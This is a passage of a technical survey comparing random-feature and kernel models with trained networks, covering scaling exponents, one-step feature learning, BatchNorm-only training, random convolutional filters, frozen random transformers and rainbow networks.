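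### Smooth targets and hidden directions

When the target is linear, feature learning can improve little on a fixed kernel. According to Misiakiewicz and Montanari, no method can halve the error of predicting zero unless n is at least proportional to d, and a fixed kernel learns linear functions from only slightly more examples.

The target sin(ωz), with z = w* · x as before, shows how the advantage grows as the target becomes less smooth. Its linear part has variance ω²exp(−ω²), and its total variance is [1 − exp(−2ω²)]/2. The target has no quadratic part, so a kernel that learns linear functions has the same error floor for every n well above d and well below d³.

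| ω | Linear share of the variance | Kernel's floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 85% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

At ω = 0.5, a trained network can gain at most one percentage point of the variance. For very smooth targets on a sphere, Petrini and colleagues found that frozen features even had a better exponent than trained ones.

A large error floor for the kernel does not guarantee that gradient descent will do better, because gradient descent first has to find the direction w*. In d = 1,000 dimensions, a random unit vector w has an overlap s = w · w* of about 1/√d, or 0.03. The gradient from the degree-k part of the target moves w towards w* with a strength proportional to s^(k−1). For a linear part, this strength is the same at any overlap. Every strictly increasing activation has a linear part, because h₁ equals the activation's average slope. The target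 z³ − 3z has neither a linear nor a quadratic part, so the strength at the start is proportional to s², which is about 0.001.

A rough calculation shows how many examples this takes. Averaging the gradient over m fresh examples leaves noise of about 1/√m in each direction. The pull towards w* is detectable only if s^(k−1) exceeds that noise, which takes about d^(k−1) examples when s is 1/√d. For z³ − 3z in 1,000 dimensions, that is a million examples, compared with 167 million for the kernel and about 7,000 for a neuron with an increasing activation. Training the hidden weights still helps, but by much less than it does with an increasing activation. The estimate applies to ordinary gradient descent that uses each example once, and other training methods may need fewer.

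In the extreme case neither approach works. The waves in Yehudai and Shamir's proof have exponentially small correlation with any fixed function. The part of the first gradient that depends on the target is a correlation between the target and a fixed function, the slope of the network's output with respect to a weight, so it contains almost no information about the wave's direction.

### Whether feature learning changes the exponent

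Feature learning might lower the error by a constant factor or make it fall at a faster rate. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) find in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* that which of these happens depends on whether the target has a finite norm under the initial kernel. As before, the kernel eigenvalues fall as i^(−α) and the squared target coefficients as i^(−(1+2αρ)), so the norm is finite when ρ exceeds 1/2.

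The model starts with N random combinations of the kernel's eigenmodes. Training adjusts the readout and changes how strongly each combination counts, but the model can still only produce functions in the span of those N combinations. If the speed of the feature updates is set to zero, it becomes a random-feature model. Each training step uses fresh examples.

With unlimited width, the error after t steps falls as

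t^(−2ρ) for fixed features,

t^(−4ρ/(1+2ρ)) for learned features, if ρ < 1/2.

For ρ = 0.25, feature learning raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.67, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 32 times as many steps instead of 100. As ρ approaches 0, the exponent nearly doubles. When ρ is above 1/2, feature learning does not change the exponent.

The target's norm matters because a product of two layers changes faster when the weights in both are larger. If the norm is finite, the weights only have to reach a limited size, so the speed-up is a constant factor. If the norm is infinite, fitting each further mode takes larger weights, so the speed-up keeps growing during training.

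With unlimited training, the error in this model falls with width N as N^(−2αρ) for ρ up to 1, whether or not the features change. This is partly because Bordelon and colleagues restricted the features to the initial N-dimensional space. They did so because a network with N = 1 could otherwise fit the target perfectly. Ghorbani and colleagues' quadratic example has no such restriction, and there training greatly reduces the width needed.

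The faster learning still uses computing power more efficiently. If computation is proportional to N · t and is divided optimally between width and training time, the error exponent is 0.30 with fixed features and 0.35 with learned ones, for α = 1.5 and ρ = 0.25.

Bordelon and colleagues argue that real datasets usually belong to the infinite-norm case. Their experiments with fully connected networks on a circle and convolutional networks on images support the predicted dependence on task difficulty. Vyas and colleagues found that a trained network improved faster than its tangent kernels, which is consistent with these results, although they varied the number of examples rather than the training time.

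### Learning one unit at a time

*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) finds a larger change in the exponent when the target is itself a wide network. The target has k hidden units, with k proportional to d, and their weight vectors point in random perpendicular directions. Its readout weights vᵢ fall as i^(−b), with b > 1/2, so some units matter much more than others. The activation, like tanh, has no quadratic part.

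They calculate the lowest error that any method could reach from n noisy examples. The direction of unit i becomes learnable when

(n/d) · vᵢ²/(noise variance + test error)

passes a threshold that depends on the activation. As n grows, the units become learnable one after another, starting with the most important, and each one produces a sudden drop in error. If k_c units are learnable, the error is of order k_c · d/n.

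While there are too few examples to learn every unit, k_c grows as (n/d)^(1/(2b)), so the error falls as n^(−(1−1/(2b))). Once all the units can be learned, the error falls as 1/n. For b = 1, the error falls as 1/√n at first, and the faster rate begins when n is around k²d, which is about two million examples for k = 100 and d = 200.

Since k is proportional to d, k²d is of order d³. For a tanh target, a fixed rotation-invariant kernel can learn only the linear part until n approaches d³, so its error would stay flat over almost that whole range. With feature learning, the error on these targets falls steadily instead.

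Nguyen and Barbier also trained networks with Adam, a form of gradient descent. Networks with about k_c hidden units came close to the best possible rates, and wider ones did worse. With n = 40,000, a network narrower than the target beat one as wide as the target, because the wider network used units with no learnable direction to fit noise. More width can therefore hurt a trained network in this setting, while it would only improve a frozen one with a well-chosen ridge.

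The derivation is heuristic. It agreed with simulations of the best possible predictor, but those simulations started from the correct directions for the learnable units, so they don't test whether an algorithm could find those directions. The Adam experiments are better evidence on that question, though they left a small gap for the least important units.

### Different exponents without feature learning

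A difference between the rates at which error falls with width and with data is not alone evidence of feature learning. Sous and Winer (2026), in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features*, obtain two exponents from a frozen random linear map with a trained readout. Their data are sparse, with input coordinate j nonzero with probability j^(−(1+p)), where p > 0. When nonzero, it has size j^(−(1+q)/2). The target is a linear function with random coefficients of similar size.

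When there are far more examples than features, the model captures roughly the N coordinates with the largest variance, and the error falls as N^(−(1+p+q)). When features are plentiful, rare coordinates limit the error. Any particular coordinate much beyond number n^(1/(1+p)) is unlikely to be nonzero in any of the n training examples. The variance of the coordinates that never appear is of order n^(−(1+p+q)/(1+p)), so the error cannot fall faster than that. For p = 1 and q = 0, doubling the width cuts the width-limited error to a quarter, while doubling the data at best halves the data-limited error.

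Sous and Winer found that the difference persists in a two-layer network with a nonlinear activation. Training the random map would not remove the error caused by the missing coordinates, because a coordinate that is zero in every training example contributes nothing to the gradient.

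## How much of the gap partial training removes

Partial training can adapt a network's features. For example, the hidden layer can be trained for a single gradient step, or the filters can stay random while the layers that combine them are trained. These networks are no longer random-feature models, because their features depend on the training targets. Comparing partially trained networks with frozen and fully trained ones shows how much adaptation is needed to close the gap.

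### One gradient step on the hidden layer

Even one step of gradient descent can let a network learn functions that it cannot learn with untrained features. Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023) calculate the effect in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* for one hidden layer when n, d and N grow in proportion. The inputs are standard normal, and the target varies along a single direction w*, with noise of variance s². They use n examples for the gradient step and another n to fit a ridge readout. With this much data, an untrained layer learns only the linear part of the target, whatever its width.

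The readout weights aᵢ start at small random values, so the initial predictions are close to zero. A step of size η then moves the weights of unit i by about

η aᵢ · (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼ σ′(wᵢ · xⱼ) xⱼ.

Replacing the slope σ′ with its average c₁ turns this into ηc₁aᵢb, where b = (1/n) Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ. All the units therefore move along the same direction b by different amounts, and the change to the weight matrix has a rank of about one. The vector b averages the inputs weighted by their targets, so it points roughly along w* if the target has a linear part. The squared cosine of the angle between b and w* is

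r² = V₁/[V₁ + (d/n)(V + s²)],

where V is the variance of the target and V₁ that of its linear part. For a noiseless ReLU target, shifted to have mean zero, the cosine is 0.65 when n = d and 0.94 when n = 10d.

After the step, unit i outputs σ(wᵢ · x + ηc₁aᵢ(b · x)). Expanding this in powers of the added term shows that each unit's output includes the features b · x, (b · x)², (b · x)³ and so on. Each aᵢ is only about 1/√N in size, so the higher powers are negligible unless η is large. Over all units and examples, the degree-k term has a size of order ηᵏn^(−(k−1)/2) relative to the untrained features. With η = n^α, it becomes larger than the untrained features once α exceeds (k − 1)/(2k).

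| Step size η | For n = 1,000 | Polynomial features added |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and n^(1/4) | 1 to 5.6 | Linear |
| Between n^(1/4) and n^(1/3) | 5.6 to 10 | Linear and quadratic |
| Between n^(1/3) and n^(3/8) | 10 to 13.3 | Linear, quadratic and cubic |

These thresholds ignore constant factors. Once the features include (b · x)², the readout can fit the quadratic part of the target with one coefficient, whereas with a frozen layer it has to learn roughly d²/2 modes.

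Moniri and colleagues also derive how far the test error falls below that of the untrained features. In terms of r, the reduction is

r²V₁G₁ for steps that add only the linear feature,

r²V₁G₁ + r⁴V₂G₂ for steps that also add the quadratic one,

where V₂ is the variance of the target's quadratic part. The factors G₁ and G₂ depend on the activation, the ridge and the ratios between n, d and N, but not on the target. As the step size grows, the error therefore drops at each threshold and stays level in between. If the target has no linear part, r is zero and the step brings no improvement, because b contains no information about w*.

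Their simulations compared two targets with the same linear part, using 1,000 examples, 300 dimensions and 500 units. The first target also had noise of variance 1, while the second had a quadratic part of variance 1 instead. The errors fell for both targets at step sizes up to about n^(1/4). At larger step sizes the two errors diverged from each other, because only the second target had a quadratic part to learn.

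Training the readout on fresh examples simplifies the proof, but ordinary training uses the same examples for all layers.

### Training only the normalisation

Deep image networks usually contain batch normalisation, which offers another way to adapt random features by training few parameters. It shifts and rescales each unit's weighted sum to have mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of images. It then passes γz + β to the activation, where z is the normalised sum, γ is a trainable scale and β is a trainable shift. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, trained these scales and shifts and froze all other weights, including the readout, at random values.

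A ReLU unit switches on where γz + β = 0, so training γ and β can move its kink, which training the readout could not do in the three-unit example. Training γ and β cannot change the direction of the first layer's weight vectors, but it can change the effective directions in later layers, because rescaling one layer's units changes the mixture that the next layer receives.

| Network and task | Readout only | Scales and shifts only | All weights |
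|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 41% | 57% | 92–93% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 27% | 61% | 92–93% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | – | 69.5% | 93.3% |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet (top five guesses) | 2.7% | 32% | – |

The number in each network's name is its depth. In the VGG networks, training the scales and shifts closes about 31% of the gap at 11 layers and about 52% at 19. Greater depth makes the readout-only network worse but improves the network with trained scales and shifts. Training the readout together with the scales and shifts raises the score from 32% to 57% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but adds only a few points on CIFAR-10.

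In ResNet-110, the scales and shifts make up 8,300 of 1.7 million parameters. To check whether any small set of weights would do as well, Frankle and colleagues instead trained two randomly chosen weights per channel (the output of one filter). Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 to 21 points lower than with trained scales and shifts. Part of the advantage of training scales and shifts seems to come from discarding features. In ResNet-110, training shrank 27% of the scales below 0.01 in absolute value, and setting those to zero did not reduce accuracy.

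Training all of a small ResNet is a better use of a small number of parameters than training only the normalisation of a larger one. With a similar number of trained parameters, the small ResNets did better by up to 5 to 10 points.

### Mixing random filters

Also training a few layers that mix channels can help much more. The accuracy of a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 rose from 48% to 63% when Frankle and colleagues also trained its readout and the 1 × 1 convolutions on its shortcut connections. A 1 × 1 convolution replaces the channels at each image position with weighted sums of those channels, without using neighbouring positions.

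Such a layer can build new filters from random ones. If Fⱼ are spatial filters and mⱼ are the mixing weights, then

Σⱼ mⱼ(Fⱼ ∗ x) = (Σⱼ mⱼFⱼ) ∗ x,

where ∗ is convolution. Mixing the outputs is the same as applying a mixed filter. For an image with one channel, nine random 3 × 3 filters are generally linearly independent, so weighted sums of them can produce any 3 × 3 filter, including an edge detector. With 64 input channels, however, a filter has 576 weights, and 64 random filters can produce only a 64-dimensional subset of the possible filters. Real networks also tend to place normalisation and an activation between the two layers, so there the identity is only a guide.

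In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze the spatial filters of standard networks at random values and trained everything else. The resulting drop in accuracy depended strongly on whether the network had 1 × 1 convolutions after its spatial filters.

| Loss of accuracy from freezing the spatial filters | With mixing (such as ResNet-50) | Without mixing (such as ResNet-18) |
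|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.6 to 1.9 points | at least 16 points |
| ImageNet | 3.2 to 8.2 points | 35.3 points |

These networks train much more than the readout. In the ImageNet version of ResNet-50, the 3 × 3 filters contain about 11 million of the 25.6 million weights, so freezing them leaves more than half of the weights trainable. In ResNet-18, freezing the spatial filters fixes about 94% of the weights. The difference between the two columns therefore reflects the number of trained weights as well as the mixing.

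In a more controlled experiment, Gavrikov and Keuper took a 20-layer ResNet without mixing layers of its own, added a 1 × 1 convolution directly after each spatial convolution, and varied the number of random filters per output channel. With 128 times the usual number of filters, the expanded network reached 91.9% on CIFAR-10 when the filters were frozen and 91.4% when they were trained, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary trained network. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 61.3%, 59.4% and 60.8%, respectively.

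In a layer with 16 input and 16 output channels, each 3 × 3 filter has 144 weights, so linear combinations of 144 random filters, nine times the usual number, can generally produce every possible filter. With at least that many, freezing the filters no longer limits what the layer can represent. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that random filters also reduce overfitting by making it harder for many filters to become alike. The frozen network's lead over the ordinary one is only about as large as the variation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the two perform equally well.

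### Transformers with random interiors

Training can change how inputs enter a network instead of adjusting its middle. A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, first converts each token (a word, number or symbol) into a vector called an embedding and adds a vector for its position. Its inner layers combine information from different positions, and an output layer, the readout, scores the possible next tokens. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze the inner layers at random values and trained the embeddings, the output layer or both.

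The experiments used networks with two inner layers of width 1,024 on four tasks: adding two numbers modulo 199, finding the value that followed a given marker earlier in a sequence, adding ten-digit numbers, and checking whether parentheses balance. The table gives median test accuracies over ten runs.

| Trained parts | Modular addition | Finding a value | Decimal addition | Parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
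| Output layer only | 0.4% | 17.7% | 27.3% | 92.3% |
| Embeddings only | 1.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All weights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |

On modular addition, the network with only a trained output layer fitted 47.9% of the training pairs but did no better than guessing on new ones. It failed because its embeddings were random. In the infinite-width limit, renaming the numbers leaves the kernel of such a network unchanged, so the kernel contains no information about which number follows which. Trained embeddings can supply that information, and in these networks they arranged the numbers around a circle, as they do in fully trained networks.

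Zhong and Andreas find that trained embeddings restrict the computation to a small subspace in which the random layers already do something useful. On modular addition, the ten largest principal components accounted for 73% of the variation in the partially trained network's embeddings, compared with 42% in the fully trained network's. Partial training works only when the task fits in a small subspace. When they trained partially random networks to imitate other small transformers, the error rose sharply as the width of the imitated transformer grew from 12 to 32.

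The same limit appears on tasks that require a lot of stored information. In a test with about 262,000 arbitrary associations and a width of 128, the network with random inner layers memorised 4.5% of them and the fully trained one memorised 80.5%. The random network had fewer trained parameters, but this explains only part of the difference, because it also stored less per trained parameter (0.4 bits against 2.9).

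On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 when fully trained. These losses are equivalent to choosing among about 14 and about 4 equally likely tokens, respectively. The random transformer wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense together. A fully trained transformer of width 32 predicted about as well as the random one, with 0.7 million trained parameters instead of 10 million.

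Training only the input and output layers is not always enough, even for simple rules. *Borrowed Geometry* (Bektursun, 2026) tested a frozen random transformer with six layers of width 5,376. A trained linear layer fed it bit strings, and another trained layer produced the answers. It served as a control, with the same width and number of layers as a frozen section of Gemma 4 31B, a language model trained on text. The table gives the share of wrong bits on sequences of length 30, where guessing gives 0.50.

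| Task | Frozen random layers, two runs | Frozen layers trained on text |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.28 and 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Binary addition | 0.38 and 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Rule 90 | 0.47 and 0.49 | 0.25 |

The random transformer's training loss stayed at chance level on Rule 90, which updates a row of cells by setting each one to 1 when exactly one of its neighbours is 1. On copying and addition, the transformer learned something and then stopped improving. In a separate robot task with a single frozen layer, random weights succeeded in under 1% of attempts. Weights trained on text averaged 60% over three runs, one of which failed completely.

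The two studies' results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different tasks and different ways of feeding in the data, and Bektursun did not tune the training settings for each task. The results show that a very wide random transformer with trained inputs and outputs can still fail on a simple rule.

### Random weights with trained statistics

Another approach tests whether training needs to set each weight precisely, by drawing random weights from a distribution taken from a trained network. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) trained 50 image networks with seven hidden layers from different random starts. They estimated the covariance of the weights in each layer, which describes the directions in which the units' weights tend to be large, and drew new Gaussian weights with the same covariances.

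Redrawing the weights of a deep network takes an extra step. A new random layer expresses the same information in rotated coordinates, so the next layer's covariance has to be rotated to match. Guth and colleagues call the result a "rainbow" network.

Networks with weights sampled from a Gaussian distribution, using covariances estimated from trained networks, classified 85% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at the largest width tested, or 89% with a retrained readout. The trained networks reached 92%. The covariances therefore captured most of what those networks had learned. The remaining gap may come from details of the weights that a Gaussian distribution leaves out, or from errors in the estimated covariances.

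The useful information in the covariances also occupies relatively few dimensions. In smaller networks with three hidden layers, it occupied about 30 of the 128 dimensions in a layer, and restricting the weights to those dimensions did not harm accuracy. Guth and colleagues also found that training changed the covariances but left the random part of the weights almost as it was. This resembles the result for a single gradient step, which adds one direction to a random matrix.

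Part of this information does not require labels. In the early layers, the directions in which the layer's inputs vary most were nearly as good a basis as the learned directions. Labels mattered more in deeper layers.

The result comes from networks that used fixed wavelet filters, which respond to edges and textures at several scales, and learned only how to mix channels. Redrawing the weights worked poorly in narrow networks, and the Gaussian description was less accurate on harder tasks.

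Schröder, Dmitriev and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Learning with Deep Structured (Random) Features*, explain why the covariance affects generalisation. They derive the test error of a ridge readout on such networks when the widths and training set grow in proportion. In this regime, the network behaves like a linear map of the input plus random noise. With unstructured random weights, the map treats all directions equally, and the error cannot fall below that of the best ridge regression on the raw inputs. Structured weights make the effective ridge penalty smaller in some directions than in others, which helps if the directions with the smaller penalty matter for the target. In a test on artificial data, a ridge readout on features from a three-layer network trained on 1,400 examples beat ridge regression on the raw inputs at every sample size tested. The theory does not cover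 networks whose trained features are strongly nonlinear.

A simpler way to choose the distribution is to calculate it from the training images. *From Dataset Spectral Geometry to Network Weights* (Chu, 2026) computes the mean image of each class and the main directions in which its images vary, places two sigmoid units along each direction, and then trains only the readout.

| Test accuracy | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
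|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen random units | 89.6% | 79.5% | 35.4% |
| Frozen units built from class statistics | 97.2% | 86.5% | 44.8% |
| All weights trained, random start | 98.0% | 88.0% | 51.4% |

The constructed units close about 90% of the gap on MNIST, 83% on Fashion-MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10. Much of the gain does not depend on the exact directions. On CIFAR-10, frozen units with random directions centred on the class means reached 41.8%, while units using the main directions of the whole dataset reached 34.7%. Where a unit's switching point lies relative to the data therefore seems to matter a lot, which is consistent with training only the shifts and scales working well.

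### Whether width can replace adaptation

Training the mixing layers comes closer to full training than any other method tested on images, but it also trains the most weights. Training the embeddings closes the whole gap on Zhong and Andreas's four tasks but leaves a large gap on language. The effect of extra width depends on which other parts of the network are trained.

When the mixing layers are trained, width can make up for frozen filters. Gavrikov and Keuper widened their 20-layer network without adding extra random filters per output channel. With 16 channels in the first block, the network performed worse with frozen filters than with trained ones, but with about 128 channels it performed equally well. Greater depth also closed the gap, at about 260 layers.

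When only the normalisation layers are trained, extra width narrows the accuracy gap with full training but does not close it. Making a 14-layer ResNet 32 times wider raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48% to 73%. Increasing the depth to 866 layers instead raised accuracy to 82%, still well below full training. For a similar number of trained scales and shifts, a deep network was about seven points more accurate than a wide one, perhaps because each additional layer lets the network recombine features it has already adjusted.

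The VGG networks score low when only the readout is trained, partly because it receives only 512 features. Xue and Roshan's much wider frozen layer reached 76.4% on CIFAR-10, higher than ResNet-110 with trained normalisation, so a wide frozen layer can beat a narrow network that is partly trained.

In Chu's experiments, widening a random layer from 446 to 4,136 units left accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost unchanged, at 35.6% and 35.4%. A random layer can probably do better, since the fully connected kernel of Lee and colleagues reached 58.6%. Chu trained the readout for only 20 passes through the data, and the random sigmoid units received such small inputs that they responded almost linearly. Widening a layer of such units mostly adds more nearly linear features.

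In Moniri and colleagues' setting, extra width cannot replace the single gradient step, because the number of training examples limits the frozen-layer model rather than the number of units. Rainbow networks also approach a fixed kernel as they get wider, but the training data have already shaped that kernel, so the level at which their performance plateaus depends on what the original networks learned.
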